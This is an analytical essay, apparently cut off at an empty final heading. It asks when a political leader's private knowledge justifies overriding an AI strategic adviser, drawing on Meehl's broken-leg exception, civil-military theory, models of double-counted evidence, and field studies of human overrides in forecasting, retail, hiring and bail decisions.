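# When a political leader's private knowledge justifies overriding an AI adviser's strategy

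## Meehl's rule for when to overrule a formula

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that recommends what a political leader should do, for example whether to sign a treaty, impose sanctions or send troops. It bases its recommendation on its inputs, meaning everything it received or could look up at the time. The leader is free to depart from the recommendation, and doing so is an override. Leaders override advice for many reasons. One reason, which is sometimes plainly right but also very easy to claim, is that the leader has private knowledge, meaning information that helps predict the outcome and is missing from the adviser's inputs.

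Suppose the adviser, which has a better record than the leader on such decisions, recommends accepting a ceasefire now instead of fighting on for better terms. The leader wants to refuse, and tells the cabinet that an ally has promised air defences, which the adviser doesn't know because no document mentions it. If the promise is real and the ally will keep it, following the adviser could be a serious mistake. But if leaders who claim such private knowledge are usually wrong, a government that lets them override the adviser loses most of the benefit of having one.

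Psychologists met this problem long before AI. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set it out in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a short book on two ways of predicting what a person will do. In statistical prediction a formula or table combines the facts about the person. In clinical prediction an expert combines them in their head. Meehl came back to the conflict between the two in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

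### The broken leg

Meehl imagines a sociologist who predicts which professors will go to the cinema on a given night, using an equation based on a few facts such as age, academic field and an introversion score. The equation gives one professor a .90 chance of going. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible sociologist would abandon the .90 estimate.

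The equation omits broken legs because they are rare. Meehl's sociologist built it from 500 cases and checked it on another 250, and nobody in either group had a broken leg. A factor that never occurs in the sample cannot get a weight. The equation isn't at fault, because a formula with a term for every rare event would need a sample far larger than anyone could collect.

Meehl explains why the sociologist can take a broken leg into account without any data on professors with broken legs. A broken leg belongs to a larger class, injuries and illnesses that keep people from moving about, and going to the cinema belongs to the class of activities that require moving about. People have a great deal of experience of how those two classes are related, and the prediction rests on that experience.

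Four marks, according to Meehl, separate the broken leg from an ordinary hunch:

- It is objectively determinable. Anyone who takes the trouble can find out whether the leg is broken.
- Its link to the outcome is near-certain. People who have just broken a leg almost never go out that evening.
- It does not depend on the other factors. The film lover and the film hater both stay at home.
- It needs no doubtful theory. Common sense gets from the leg to the prediction.

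Meehl contrasts this with the case of a patient called Jones. The clinicians discussing the case want to depart from a formula's prediction because of Jones's "mother problem". This reason has none of the four marks. Two clinicians may disagree on whether Jones has such a problem. It is only loosely linked to anything Jones will do, it may push a timid patient one way and an angry patient the other, and the clinicians need a contested theory of personality to get from it to a prediction.

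Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much this matters. A 90% chance of going to the cinema is odds of 9 to 1. A new fact brings those odds down to even if its likelihood ratio is 9, meaning that it is nine times as likely on nights when the professor stays in as on nights when the professor goes out. If a newly broken leg turns up on 2% of nights at home and on one in 10,000 nights out, its ratio is 200, and the chance of a trip to the cinema falls from 90% to about 4%. If clinicians report a hunch in 60% of the cases where it would be right and in 40% of the cases where it would be wrong, its ratio is 1.5, and the 90% chance falls only to about 86%. The hunch contains some information, but too little to reverse the prediction, even if the clinician feels as sure of it as of the broken leg.

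Meehl granted that people must use their own judgment for most decisions, because no formula exists. Where a formula exists and disagrees with their judgment, he thought judgment should win if the situation is as clear as a broken leg (the "broken-leg exception"), and otherwise "very, very seldom". He also wanted clinicians to state their odds in advance, so that others could score the exceptions afterwards.

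### The evidence behind the rule

Meehl was strict because of the results of 27 studies, available by 1957, that compared clinicians with a statistical method on the same prediction. The statistical method did better in 17 of them, and the two were about equal in the other 10. Meehl doubted that the studies showed clinicians at their best, and invited those who believed in the clinicians to run better ones.

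Many later studies supported the result, though less starkly. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians often did just as well, and they did substantially better in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. These findings concern simple formulas and the professionals of their day, so they give no error rate for a prime minister facing a modern AI system. But they do bear on an argument that leaders are likely to make, that whoever knows more should decide.

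Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, sorted the comparisons by what information each side had. When both had identical facts, the formula consistently did better. In several other studies the expert had all the formula's information and more, and the formula still did better. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, for example, parole interviewers met prisoners due for a decision, had the earlier staff reports to hand, and rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of further crime. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail; the largest correlation was .06. A model using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the past year) reached .22. That is a weak prediction, but the interviewers did worse with the same three facts and a conversation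 with the prisoner. Grove and colleagues likewise found that clinicians did relatively badly when the evidence included an interview.

A story about graduate admissions at the University of Oregon partly explains why extra information can fail to help. Dawes had found that a simple cut-off on grades and test scores would have screened out 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The following year he told the committee that the cut-off was in force, but secretly sent it any applicant below the line who seemed to have a special strength that grades and scores did not reflect. The committee did not notice, and rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the line with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. The same may well hold for a leader's private knowledge.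 A secret that favours the leader's plan looks less decisive if there are also secrets, which the leader has not looked for, that favour the adviser's strategy.

Experts also did badly when they could see the formula's answer and were free to improve on it. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people guessed which of several baseball players had won an annual award, knowing that a single rule (choose the player whose team finished higher) was right 70% of the time. The people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. By 1993 researchers had run this kind of test in only a few settings, but they have since measured how well overrides did in other fields.

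The exceptions are mainly medical. Intensive care specialists who had examined the patient, taken a history and read the X-rays predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors had noticed something at the bedside that the score left out, which would be private knowledge as the term is used here. They also suspect that adding this information to the formula might have made it as accurate as the doctors. They note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than such judgement did.

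All this counts less against the leader in the ceasefire example than it first appears to, because Meehl's ground rules for a fair comparison required both sides to use the same data. Such a comparison tests how well people combine facts, and it excludes private knowledge. Where the experts did know more, the extra knowledge was mostly impressions from interviews and files, closer to the example of Jones's mother than to that of the broken leg. The studies are therefore good evidence that knowing more does not by itself justify an override, but poor evidence of how often a leader's claim to a decisive fact is true.

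Meehl's equation has no input for a broken leg, but a leader can tell an AI adviser about a secret promise in one sentence, if secrecy allows.

### AI advice to governments in 2026

Leaders and their staffs already consult AI systems, though there is little public record of it. The United Arab Emirates has done so formally, with its cabinet approving a "Cabinet AI Advisor" in September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter put to ministers and recommend what to do. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". That set would presumably include something a minister heard in a private conversation only if an official had added it.

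In the United States, the use of AI advice seems to be informal. According to an official who attended a meeting in December 2025, President Trump spent hours there questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot (Cortellessa, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, 2026). He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome it. American forces seized Maduro weeks later, but no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation (The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026). House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the White House that the law requires it to preserve such prompts and answers.

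An AI adviser such as a chatbot also differs from an equation because its user chooses what to put in each time, whereas Meehl's sociologist enters the same few facts for every professor. The chatbot's inputs therefore depend partly on the person who may later want to override its answer. South Korean politicians argued about this in October 2026, after President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini to defend his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that supported them, and that one accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office said he had only checked points of law.

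None of these accounts describes a leader who rejected an AI adviser's strategy because of private knowledge, so for now the claim has to be judged by its type. Meehl's marks are one way to start.

### Three kinds of private knowledge

A private assurance is a promise that another government has made to the leader but not made public. For example, an ally's president might tell the leader by telephone that her air force will join in if the fighting resumes. An interpreter or note-taker would probably be on the line, so whether she said it is an objective matter. An assurance therefore seems to have the mark of being determinable, at least as to the words, but it's weaker on the other marks. Allies break promises and governments fall, so the link to the outcome is well short of certain. Whether she keeps her word will also depend on how the war is going by then, which the adviser's inputs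 may already cover. There also has to be some theory, even a commonsense one, that explains why she would take the risk.

Political limits are things a leader cannot do, or cannot keep doing, because of domestic opposition, law or promises, and they vary in how many of the four marks they have. A treaty that needs a vote in parliament and lacks the votes comes close to having all four. Anyone can count the votes, the treaty fails without them, its strategic merits don't change that, and seeing it takes no theory of public opinion. But a limit this firm is usually public, and the adviser may well already have that information. What leaders know privately tends to be less certain. If a coalition partner threatens to leave the government, the threat is at least a fact, although the partner may be bluffing. A feeling that voters will not tolerate another winter of high fuel prices is itself a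 forecast, and seems to have none of the marks.

A leader's judgement of what a rival leader intends, formed largely from personal contact, is the closest parallel to Jones's mother problem. If the leader leaves a meeting with the impression that the rival is tired of the war, nobody else can check that impression, and the rival may have wanted to give it. What the rival does next will depend on his generals and his money as well as his mood, and predicting his decision from his mood requires a theory of character. The judgement therefore appears to have none of the four marks. If the rival said something specific in front of an interpreter, others can check what he said, so his statement is a better candidate for a broken leg than the leader's impression.

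## Checking that the adviser really lacks the knowledge

Before anyone tests whether a leader's private knowledge is reliable, someone should check that it is knowledge and that the adviser lacks it. This means finding out what kind of claim the leader is making and whether the adviser already has the same information in another form. An aide could do much of this work, and it will probably settle some disputes between leader and adviser immediately.

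### Facts, judgements and preferences

The leader in the ceasefire example wants to fight on, against the adviser's recommendation. Very different reasons could lie behind that wish:

- A fact that the adviser lacks. An ally has privately promised air defences, and nothing in the inputs mentions the promise.
- A different judgement of evidence that both have. The leader has read the same battlefield reports as the adviser, and thinks the enemy is closer to collapse than the adviser estimates.
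- A preference about what to risk, and for whom. The leader accepts all the adviser's estimates, but would rather risk another year of war than leave two occupied towns under enemy rule.

Only the promise is private knowledge. When the leader and the adviser read the same battlefield reports differently, their disagreement is the kind that Meehl's studies tested, and the experts in those studies mostly did worse or tied. The wish to free the towns isn't a prediction, so the adviser's record of accuracy doesn't count against it.

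An aide can sort most claims of private knowledge by asking the leader two questions. The first is whether the leader would expect the adviser's recommendation to change if it had everything the leader has seen and heard. A yes suggests that the adviser is missing a fact. The second is whether the leader would still reject the recommendation if they and the adviser agreed on the chance of every outcome. A yes suggests that the leader has a different preference. A leader who answers no to both disagrees with the adviser about the evidence.

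A leader's claim often mixes several things. "The public will never accept this treaty" could rest on a private poll, a hunch about voters, or the leader's own reluctance to risk losing support. An account of a summit can mix what the rival said with the leader's impression of him. The aide should write these down separately, because they need different tests.

Preferences are the easiest to mislabel, since people often argue about them as if they were estimates. According to CNAS's *Risk Friction* (2017), civilian leaders in several American administrations accused the military of excessive caution, or of inflating the number of troops a task would need. Some suspected commanders of exaggerating what operations would take in order to avoid them. The think tank traces some of this friction to differences in how the two sides view risk. An AI adviser could cause the same confusion. It can't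 recommend a strategy without some ranking of outcomes, and if the leader hasn't supplied one, the recommendation will rest on somebody else's.

### Why a preference needs no secret

A leader who overrides the adviser because of a preference relies on authority and needs no private knowledge. Peter Feaver, who studies relations between American civilians and their armed forces, has made an influential defence of that authority. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2005) treats the civilian executive as a principal and the military as its agent, which the civilians have to monitor because obedience isn't automatic. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) describes the main norm for democracies as "that civilians have the right to be wrong", and grants that it strains military professionalism.

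In Faculti's (2023) summary of the model, civilians have the right to be wrong about the use of force because they answer to the public. A general may know more about war than a president, but voters can't remove the general. Civilians can still face consequences for using this right. Liang, in *Celebrating the Civilian's Right to be Wrong on Military Matters*, defends the principle in the awkward case of Thomas Modly, the acting US Navy secretary who lost his post after an outcry over how he handled a coronavirus outbreak on an aircraft carrier. Liang accepts that Modly may have deserved to go but still thinks the episode shows damage to the principle.

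All this seems to apply to an AI adviser, which voters can't remove either. It applies less well to a government that doesn't answer to voters, such as the United Arab Emirates', which has a Cabinet AI Advisor.

The right to be wrong that Feaver describes gives a leader the authority to decide, whether or not the decision is good. A leader therefore has the authority to fight on because of a promised air defence system even if the promise doesn't exist. But in that case the planes will still get through, so a leader who is asked about the promise can't answer by appealing to that right.

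The right also comes with duties. In a 2015 essay, *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, Feaver rejects an attempt by the political scientist James Golby to fix in advance which questions belong to soldiers (whether an option is feasible) and which to civilians (what the aims are). Feaver thinks civilian leaders draw that line themselves and can move it next time, but are obliged to hear unwelcome advice and not misrepresent it in public. A KUNC (2011) essay on President Obama's Afghanistan strategy goes further. It treats giving the troops who would stay a convincing reason to go on risking their lives as something democratic theory requires of the president, and considers whether he had done so.

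A leader can explain a preference more easily than a secret, because doing so reveals nothing confidential. If a leader says the reason for an override is classified, and the aide finds it is really a preference, something has gone wrong.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay use economics to reach a similar division of labour. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction, or using data to fill in missing information, easier. Good data and judgement about what matters then become more valuable, because prediction has to be combined with them. They argue that AI therefore makes people more important in war, where good data and clear aims are often missing.

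Their "judgment" is close to what this section calls preference. They would count a leader's own reading of the battlefield reports as a rival prediction, and a secret promise as data.

Feaver would agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay that the leader should decide about the occupied towns, but for a different reason. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that somebody has to supply the judgement that a predicting machine lacks. That argument looks weaker for a system that recommends whole strategies, because such a system already weighs outcomes against each other. Feaver's argument would still hold if the adviser weighed them wisely, because it doesn't depend on the civilian being the better judge.

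### When the adviser already has the fact in another form

If the claim is about a fact, the aide's next job is to look for it in the adviser's inputs. If a diplomatic cable there mentions the promise, the knowledge isn't private. The adviser may have overlooked the cable, and the remedy is to point to it and ask again.

The check is harder when no document mentions the promise but the adviser has seen its effects. An ally that plans to send air defences has to train crews, book transport and find the money, and satellites or journalists may pick up any of these. The adviser can raise its estimate of the ally's help from these signs alone.

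Suppose the adviser starts with a 20% chance that an ally will join the fighting, and raises it to 30% when satellite photographs show the ally's troops moving. The odds have gone from 1:4 to 3:7, so the troop movements have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The leader's envoy then returns from the ally's capital and reports in confidence that the army is mobilising. The leader treats this as new evidence, multiplies the odds by 1.7 again, and gets about 42%. But the envoy has described the same mobilisation that the satellites photographed, so the estimate should still be 30%. If fighting on is the better choice only when the chance of the ally's help is above 40% (the switching point), the leader has reversed the decision by counting the same evidence twice.

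The envoy's report may still contain something new. If the adviser thought the troops might be on exercise, and the envoy saw the government calling up reservists, the call-up deserves some weight. The aide should therefore ask how the envoy knows each thing in the report. If the envoy heard about the mobilisation at a briefing based on the same photographs, that part of the report adds no new evidence.

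Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derive mathematically how much it harms the decisions of a person who combines their own information with an AI system's. They begin with the value of one signal given another, which is how much a person's expected loss falls when they add the AI's signal to their own and use both as well as possible.

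That value depends heavily on whether the signals are independent. In a medical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if they read the same X-ray and always made the same mistakes, the second flag would leave the chance at 6.5%. Independence is also the best argument for taking private knowledge seriously, because an independent report can justify an action that neither the leader's nor the adviser's evidence would justify alone.

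### What double counting costs

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI system each draw clues from a common pool and average them. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Seeing the AI's answer never makes the person do worse, on average, if they allow for the overlap. If they ignore it, they count the shared clues twice, which can do more harm than the AI's new clues do good.

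For example, suppose that the person's evidence, the AI's evidence and the general background knowledge are all equally strong, and that the overlap is 85%. In the model, the expected squared error is then 0.50 for either the person or the AI alone. Combining the two correctly would reduce it to 0.48, but combining them as if they were independent raises it to 0.52, so the person would have done better alone. The average loss is small, but it can matter a great deal when an estimate lies near the point where the best decision changes.

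The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error when the person ignores the overlap and has evidence as strong as the background knowledge. The numbers in the last three columns are the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
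| Low (45%) | never | below about 1.5 | above about 1.5 |
| Intermediate (67%) | below about 0.7 | about 0.7 to 1.1 | above about 1.1 |
| High (85%) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is under a half, more of the AI's clues are new than repeated, so even a careless person gains from a weak system. At intermediate overlap, a weak system does harm, and only a stronger one adds enough new evidence to make up for the double counting. At high overlap, the combination is never best. The AI alone eventually does best in every row, but only because the person combines the evidence badly. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would always have something to add.

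The case for an override depends on what the leader knows that the adviser doesn't. The adviser may already have most of the leader's evidence, even when the leader has little of the adviser's. Suppose an adviser draws on 1,000 relevant items, and the leader knows ten, eight of which are among the 1,000. The adviser has 80% of the leader's evidence, although the leader has less than 1% of the adviser's.

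The model's error formula treats the leader and the adviser alike, so the one-half threshold also applies with their roles exchanged. If the adviser has less than half of the leader's evidence, adding the leader's judgment improves the adviser's estimate, even with some double counting. If the adviser has more than half, adding it makes the estimate worse unless the leader's evidence is strong compared with the adviser's. When the adviser has 80% of the leader's evidence, the leader would need at least 600 items to improve the estimate, but has ten.

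This calculation doesn't cover Meehl's broken-leg exception, which is for a fact that outweighs everything else. The model assumes that no single clue dominates, but one such fact among the leader's ten could be enough to justify overriding the adviser. The model does describe the information leaders get most days, such as briefings, phone calls and impressions, much of which has probably reached the adviser by another route.

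Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system gets better at using the same pool of information, but can change when the system gains access to a new pool. So if a government connects its adviser to diplomatic cables, a leader's idea of what the adviser doesn't know may immediately be out of date.

Some evidence suggests that professionals make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues of radiologists using AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. A leader with a private briefing seems at least as likely to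 neglect the overlap, because a briefing marked secret feels new even when the AI already has the information.

### Listing what the adviser used

People can also give a valuable private fact too little weight. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, ran three experiments on forecasting product demand. In the first, held online, participants made predictions for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, using about the same weights each time, whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked.

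Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and a participant predicts 140. A participant who always splits the difference will answer 120. That is too low if the participant knows about an outdoor festival that the algorithm didn't account for, and too high if the participant only has a hunch. Always splitting the difference increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which variables the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. They call this feature transparency. It works even when nobody can see how the algorithm reaches its answer because, as the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* explains, it only involves telling people which inputs the algorithm considers. In the third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private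 information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

These percentages come from forecasting sales, and I would not expect them to hold for a head of government who makes a few large decisions and has a stake in each. The underlying problem does seem general, though, because people can't tell whether their information is new if they don't know what the algorithm already has. Averaging may also be worse in statecraft than in sales forecasting. A leader who compromises between a ceasefire and an offensive could end up with a small offensive, which might be wrong whether or not the air defences arrive.

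An adviser should list its inputs and assumptions beside its recommendation. For the ceasefire, the list might show that the latest intelligence report dates from 3 March and that no document mentions a promise of air defences. It might also show that the adviser puts the chance of an ally sending them by summer at 25% and ranks the safety of the capital above the return of the occupied towns. The aide can then check whether the documents contain the leader's fact, use the 25% to judge how much the adviser has inferred from public evidence, and ask whether the leader shares the ranking.

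The estimate matters most when nobody can list all the inputs, as with a chatbot that learned from vast amounts of text. If such an adviser already puts the chance of air defences at 80%, a private promise can't add much, however the adviser reached that figure. The aide should ask for the estimate in neutral words, before anyone tells the adviser what the leader believes. The South Korean politicians who got opposite answers from Gemini showed how much an answer can depend on the question.

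A list of the adviser's inputs is safer than a persuasive explanation of its advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The explanations apparently made the students more willing to follow the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A statement that none of the adviser's documents mention air defences can help a leader do that.

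Even a plain list can mislead if it is short. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case for a busy reader. It distinguishes naive readers, who take these facts at face value and fill the gaps with averages, from sophisticated readers, who also ask why the algorithm chose them.

In one of their examples, with a figure filled in, a case consists of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and every combination is equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of them, and it shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both numbers. A naive reader, who ignores how the number was chosen, makes an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown the second number.

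No government would design a list like that, but leaders could easily make a simpler version of the naive reader's mistake. If the adviser lists the five inputs that most affected its recommendation, the ally's mobilisation may be missing because it came sixth. A leader who doesn't see it there may conclude that the adviser doesn't know about it and so count it twice.

Listing all the adviser's inputs isn't a full solution either. In a simulation by Guo and Spiess, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, a naive reader did better with ten facts chosen separately for each home than with all 43. A minister with a 400-page list of inputs would probably miss the relevant line too. It seems best to give the leader a short list and the rule that produced it, and to keep the full record for the aide to search.

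The short list should also quote the inputs directly. Guo and Spiess point out that a language model's summary of a case may contain errors, whereas a fact picked out of the record is still correct even if a language model picked it. The model can still leave out the passage that matters, so the aide also has to search the full record for anything that bears on whether this ally will send air defences. It would be wise to search for several allies at once, because a search for only one could reveal the secret to anyone who can read the adviser's logs.

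## How often overrides based on private knowledge prove right

Suppose the aide has searched the adviser's inputs and found no trace of the promised air defences. The leader then knows something the adviser doesn't, but acting on it may still turn out worse than following the advice. Nobody appears to have measured how well leaders' overrides of an AI adviser's strategy turn out, so the evidence has to come from companies, courts and clinics, where researchers have done this for people who overrode simpler systems. Arithmetic also limits what overrides can achieve in any field.

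### The most that overrides can add

If an adviser recommends the better option in 90 of 100 decisions with two options each, such as accepting or refusing a ceasefire, at most 10 overrides can be improvements. Any others replace the better option with the worse one. A leader who overrides 20 times can at best correct all 10 errors and spoil 10 good recommendations, which leaves accuracy at 90%. With more than 20 overrides, accuracy must fall below 90%, however good the leader's information is.

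An override rate above twice the adviser's error rate always lowers accuracy. If the adviser is right in 95 of 100 cases, at most 5 overrides can correct an error. The rest replace a right answer with a wrong one, so more than 10 overrides must lower accuracy. Having more than two options doesn't raise this limit, because an override can then also replace one wrong option with another, which doesn't improve accuracy.

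Real leaders won't find every error. Even a skilled leader, who overrides the adviser in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and only 10% of the cases where it is right, would make 8 good overrides and 9 bad ones in 100 decisions if the adviser is right 90% of the time. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the same leader would make 4 good overrides and 9 or 10 bad ones, so only about 30% of the overrides would be right. For half of the overrides to be right, the leader would have to be 9 times as likely to override the first adviser when it is wrong as when it is right, and 19 times as likely with the second.

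The ceiling on how many overrides can help assumes that the adviser's record includes cases where leaders held private knowledge. Suppose a government tests its adviser on past decisions with complete files, and the adviser gets 90% right. The leader then faces 100 new decisions and has a relevant secret in 20 of them. The adviser might still be right in 72 of the 80 ordinary cases, but in only 10 of the other 20. It would then be wrong 18 times, so up to 18 overrides could help, rather than the 10 expected from the test. A fairer test would give the adviser only the documents that the leader's staff had at the time.

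The ceiling also gives every decision equal weight. One override that keeps a country from losing a war could outweigh several that each prolong a negotiation by a month.

### Sales planners and good news

Many companies forecast each product's sales with a simple statistical method, and planners then adjust the forecast for things the method can't know, such as a coming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies with actual sales. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this to optimism.

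*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same research, gives the share of adjustments that went in the right direction. In the paper, a large adjustment is one above the company's median for adjustments in the same direction.

| Adjustment | Three manufacturers | One retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
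| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

Overall, about a third of the adjustments went the wrong way. Many others went in the right direction but too far, which can also do harm. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, while its downward adjustments cut it from 41% to 29%.

Fildes and colleagues treated the size of an adjustment as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was, since people with doubtful information tend to make smaller changes. If so, the results fit Meehl's rule, because strong information justified a correction far more often than weak information did. But even the large upward adjustments were in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases at the manufacturers and two-fifths at the retailer.

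The researchers also tested whether the planners' information was right but their timing was off, an excuse leaders might use too. If the planners had only been early, nearly all their next adjustments should have gone the right way. But at the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed a mistake also went the wrong way.

Some adjustments may have rested on no information. In laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review, people often changed forecasts because they saw patterns in random ups and downs. In one study, participants kept doing this even while a display showed that it was costing them money. Adjustments for a specific event that the forecast left out usually helped, if the information about the event was reliable.

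The promise of air defences is good news for the plan the leader already prefers, so it most closely matches an upward adjustment. A private warning that an ally is about to pull out would be closer to a downward one. However, the planners were correcting a weak system. At the retailer, repeating the last week's sales would have been more accurate than both the system's forecasts and the adjusted ones. A leader has much less to correct in the advice of a capable AI.

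### Contacts and pressure

The most encouraging result for leaders comes from a chain of car-parts shops. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that picked out poorly selling parts for removal. The company's buyers could keep a part anyway, and did so for more than half of the tool's picks. By the arithmetic above, overriding at that rate could raise accuracy only if the tool was wrong about more than a quarter of its picks.

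For 12 months, a parts retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random, in a trial covering more than 30,000 products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the shops that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. Overrides for parts that were new to the market raised profits by more than 23%, but most parts were not new, so overrides lowered profits overall.

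The buyers seem to have done well on new parts because they talked regularly to manufacturers such as Bosch. A new part has no sales history for a tool to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy the parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers are the first to see which parts sell. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned this from interviews and did not test it directly, but it is a plausible case of private knowledge gained through personal contact. The same buyers did worse than the tool on older parts, where the sales history was probably a better guide than their contacts.

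Overrides can also reflect what a leader's contacts want. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a stocking model for both company-owned and independent stores. They chose less stock than the model advised only 7% of the time for company-owned stores, but 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners wanted less stock. Those decisions for independent stores were worse because the stores missed likely sales. A leader who reports that a coalition partner can't accept a ceasefire may similarly be passing on the partner's wishes.

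### Hiring managers and judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Half of workers in these jobs leave within 99 days, and new workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms adopted the test. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour.

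Their data for the period after testing cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires. On average, the managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers had learned something from interviews that the test missed. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. If the managers had known something, the people they hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, the greens they had passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that gap could be chance. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red. Exceptions also didn't improve output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

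The study's data don't include job offers. Some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only because every green applicant had declined. The results also held in the subset of cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

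Some judges may override because they are more lenient, which is a preference, and others because they predict differently. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone. This works because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

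Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, in similar cases, and had similar years of experience. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions using only the facts available to both the judges and the original algorithm. The better judges did better than the predictions of their own decisions, so whatever else they were using helped them, while the worse judges did worse than the predictions of theirs.

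In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The worse judges also reacted to vivid but uninformative events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants who had no connection to it. A leader whom one ally has just let down could easily make the same mistake about another.

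Most of the judges' private information was in writing. They usually decided from a report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and took place by video. The study therefore provides little evidence about impressions formed in person.

Angelova and colleagues cite research showing a similar split among doctors who depart from guidelines. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder. But doctors also follow medication guidelines less often when they or their close relatives are the patients, perhaps because they know something the guidelines leave out.

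### Experiments with AI

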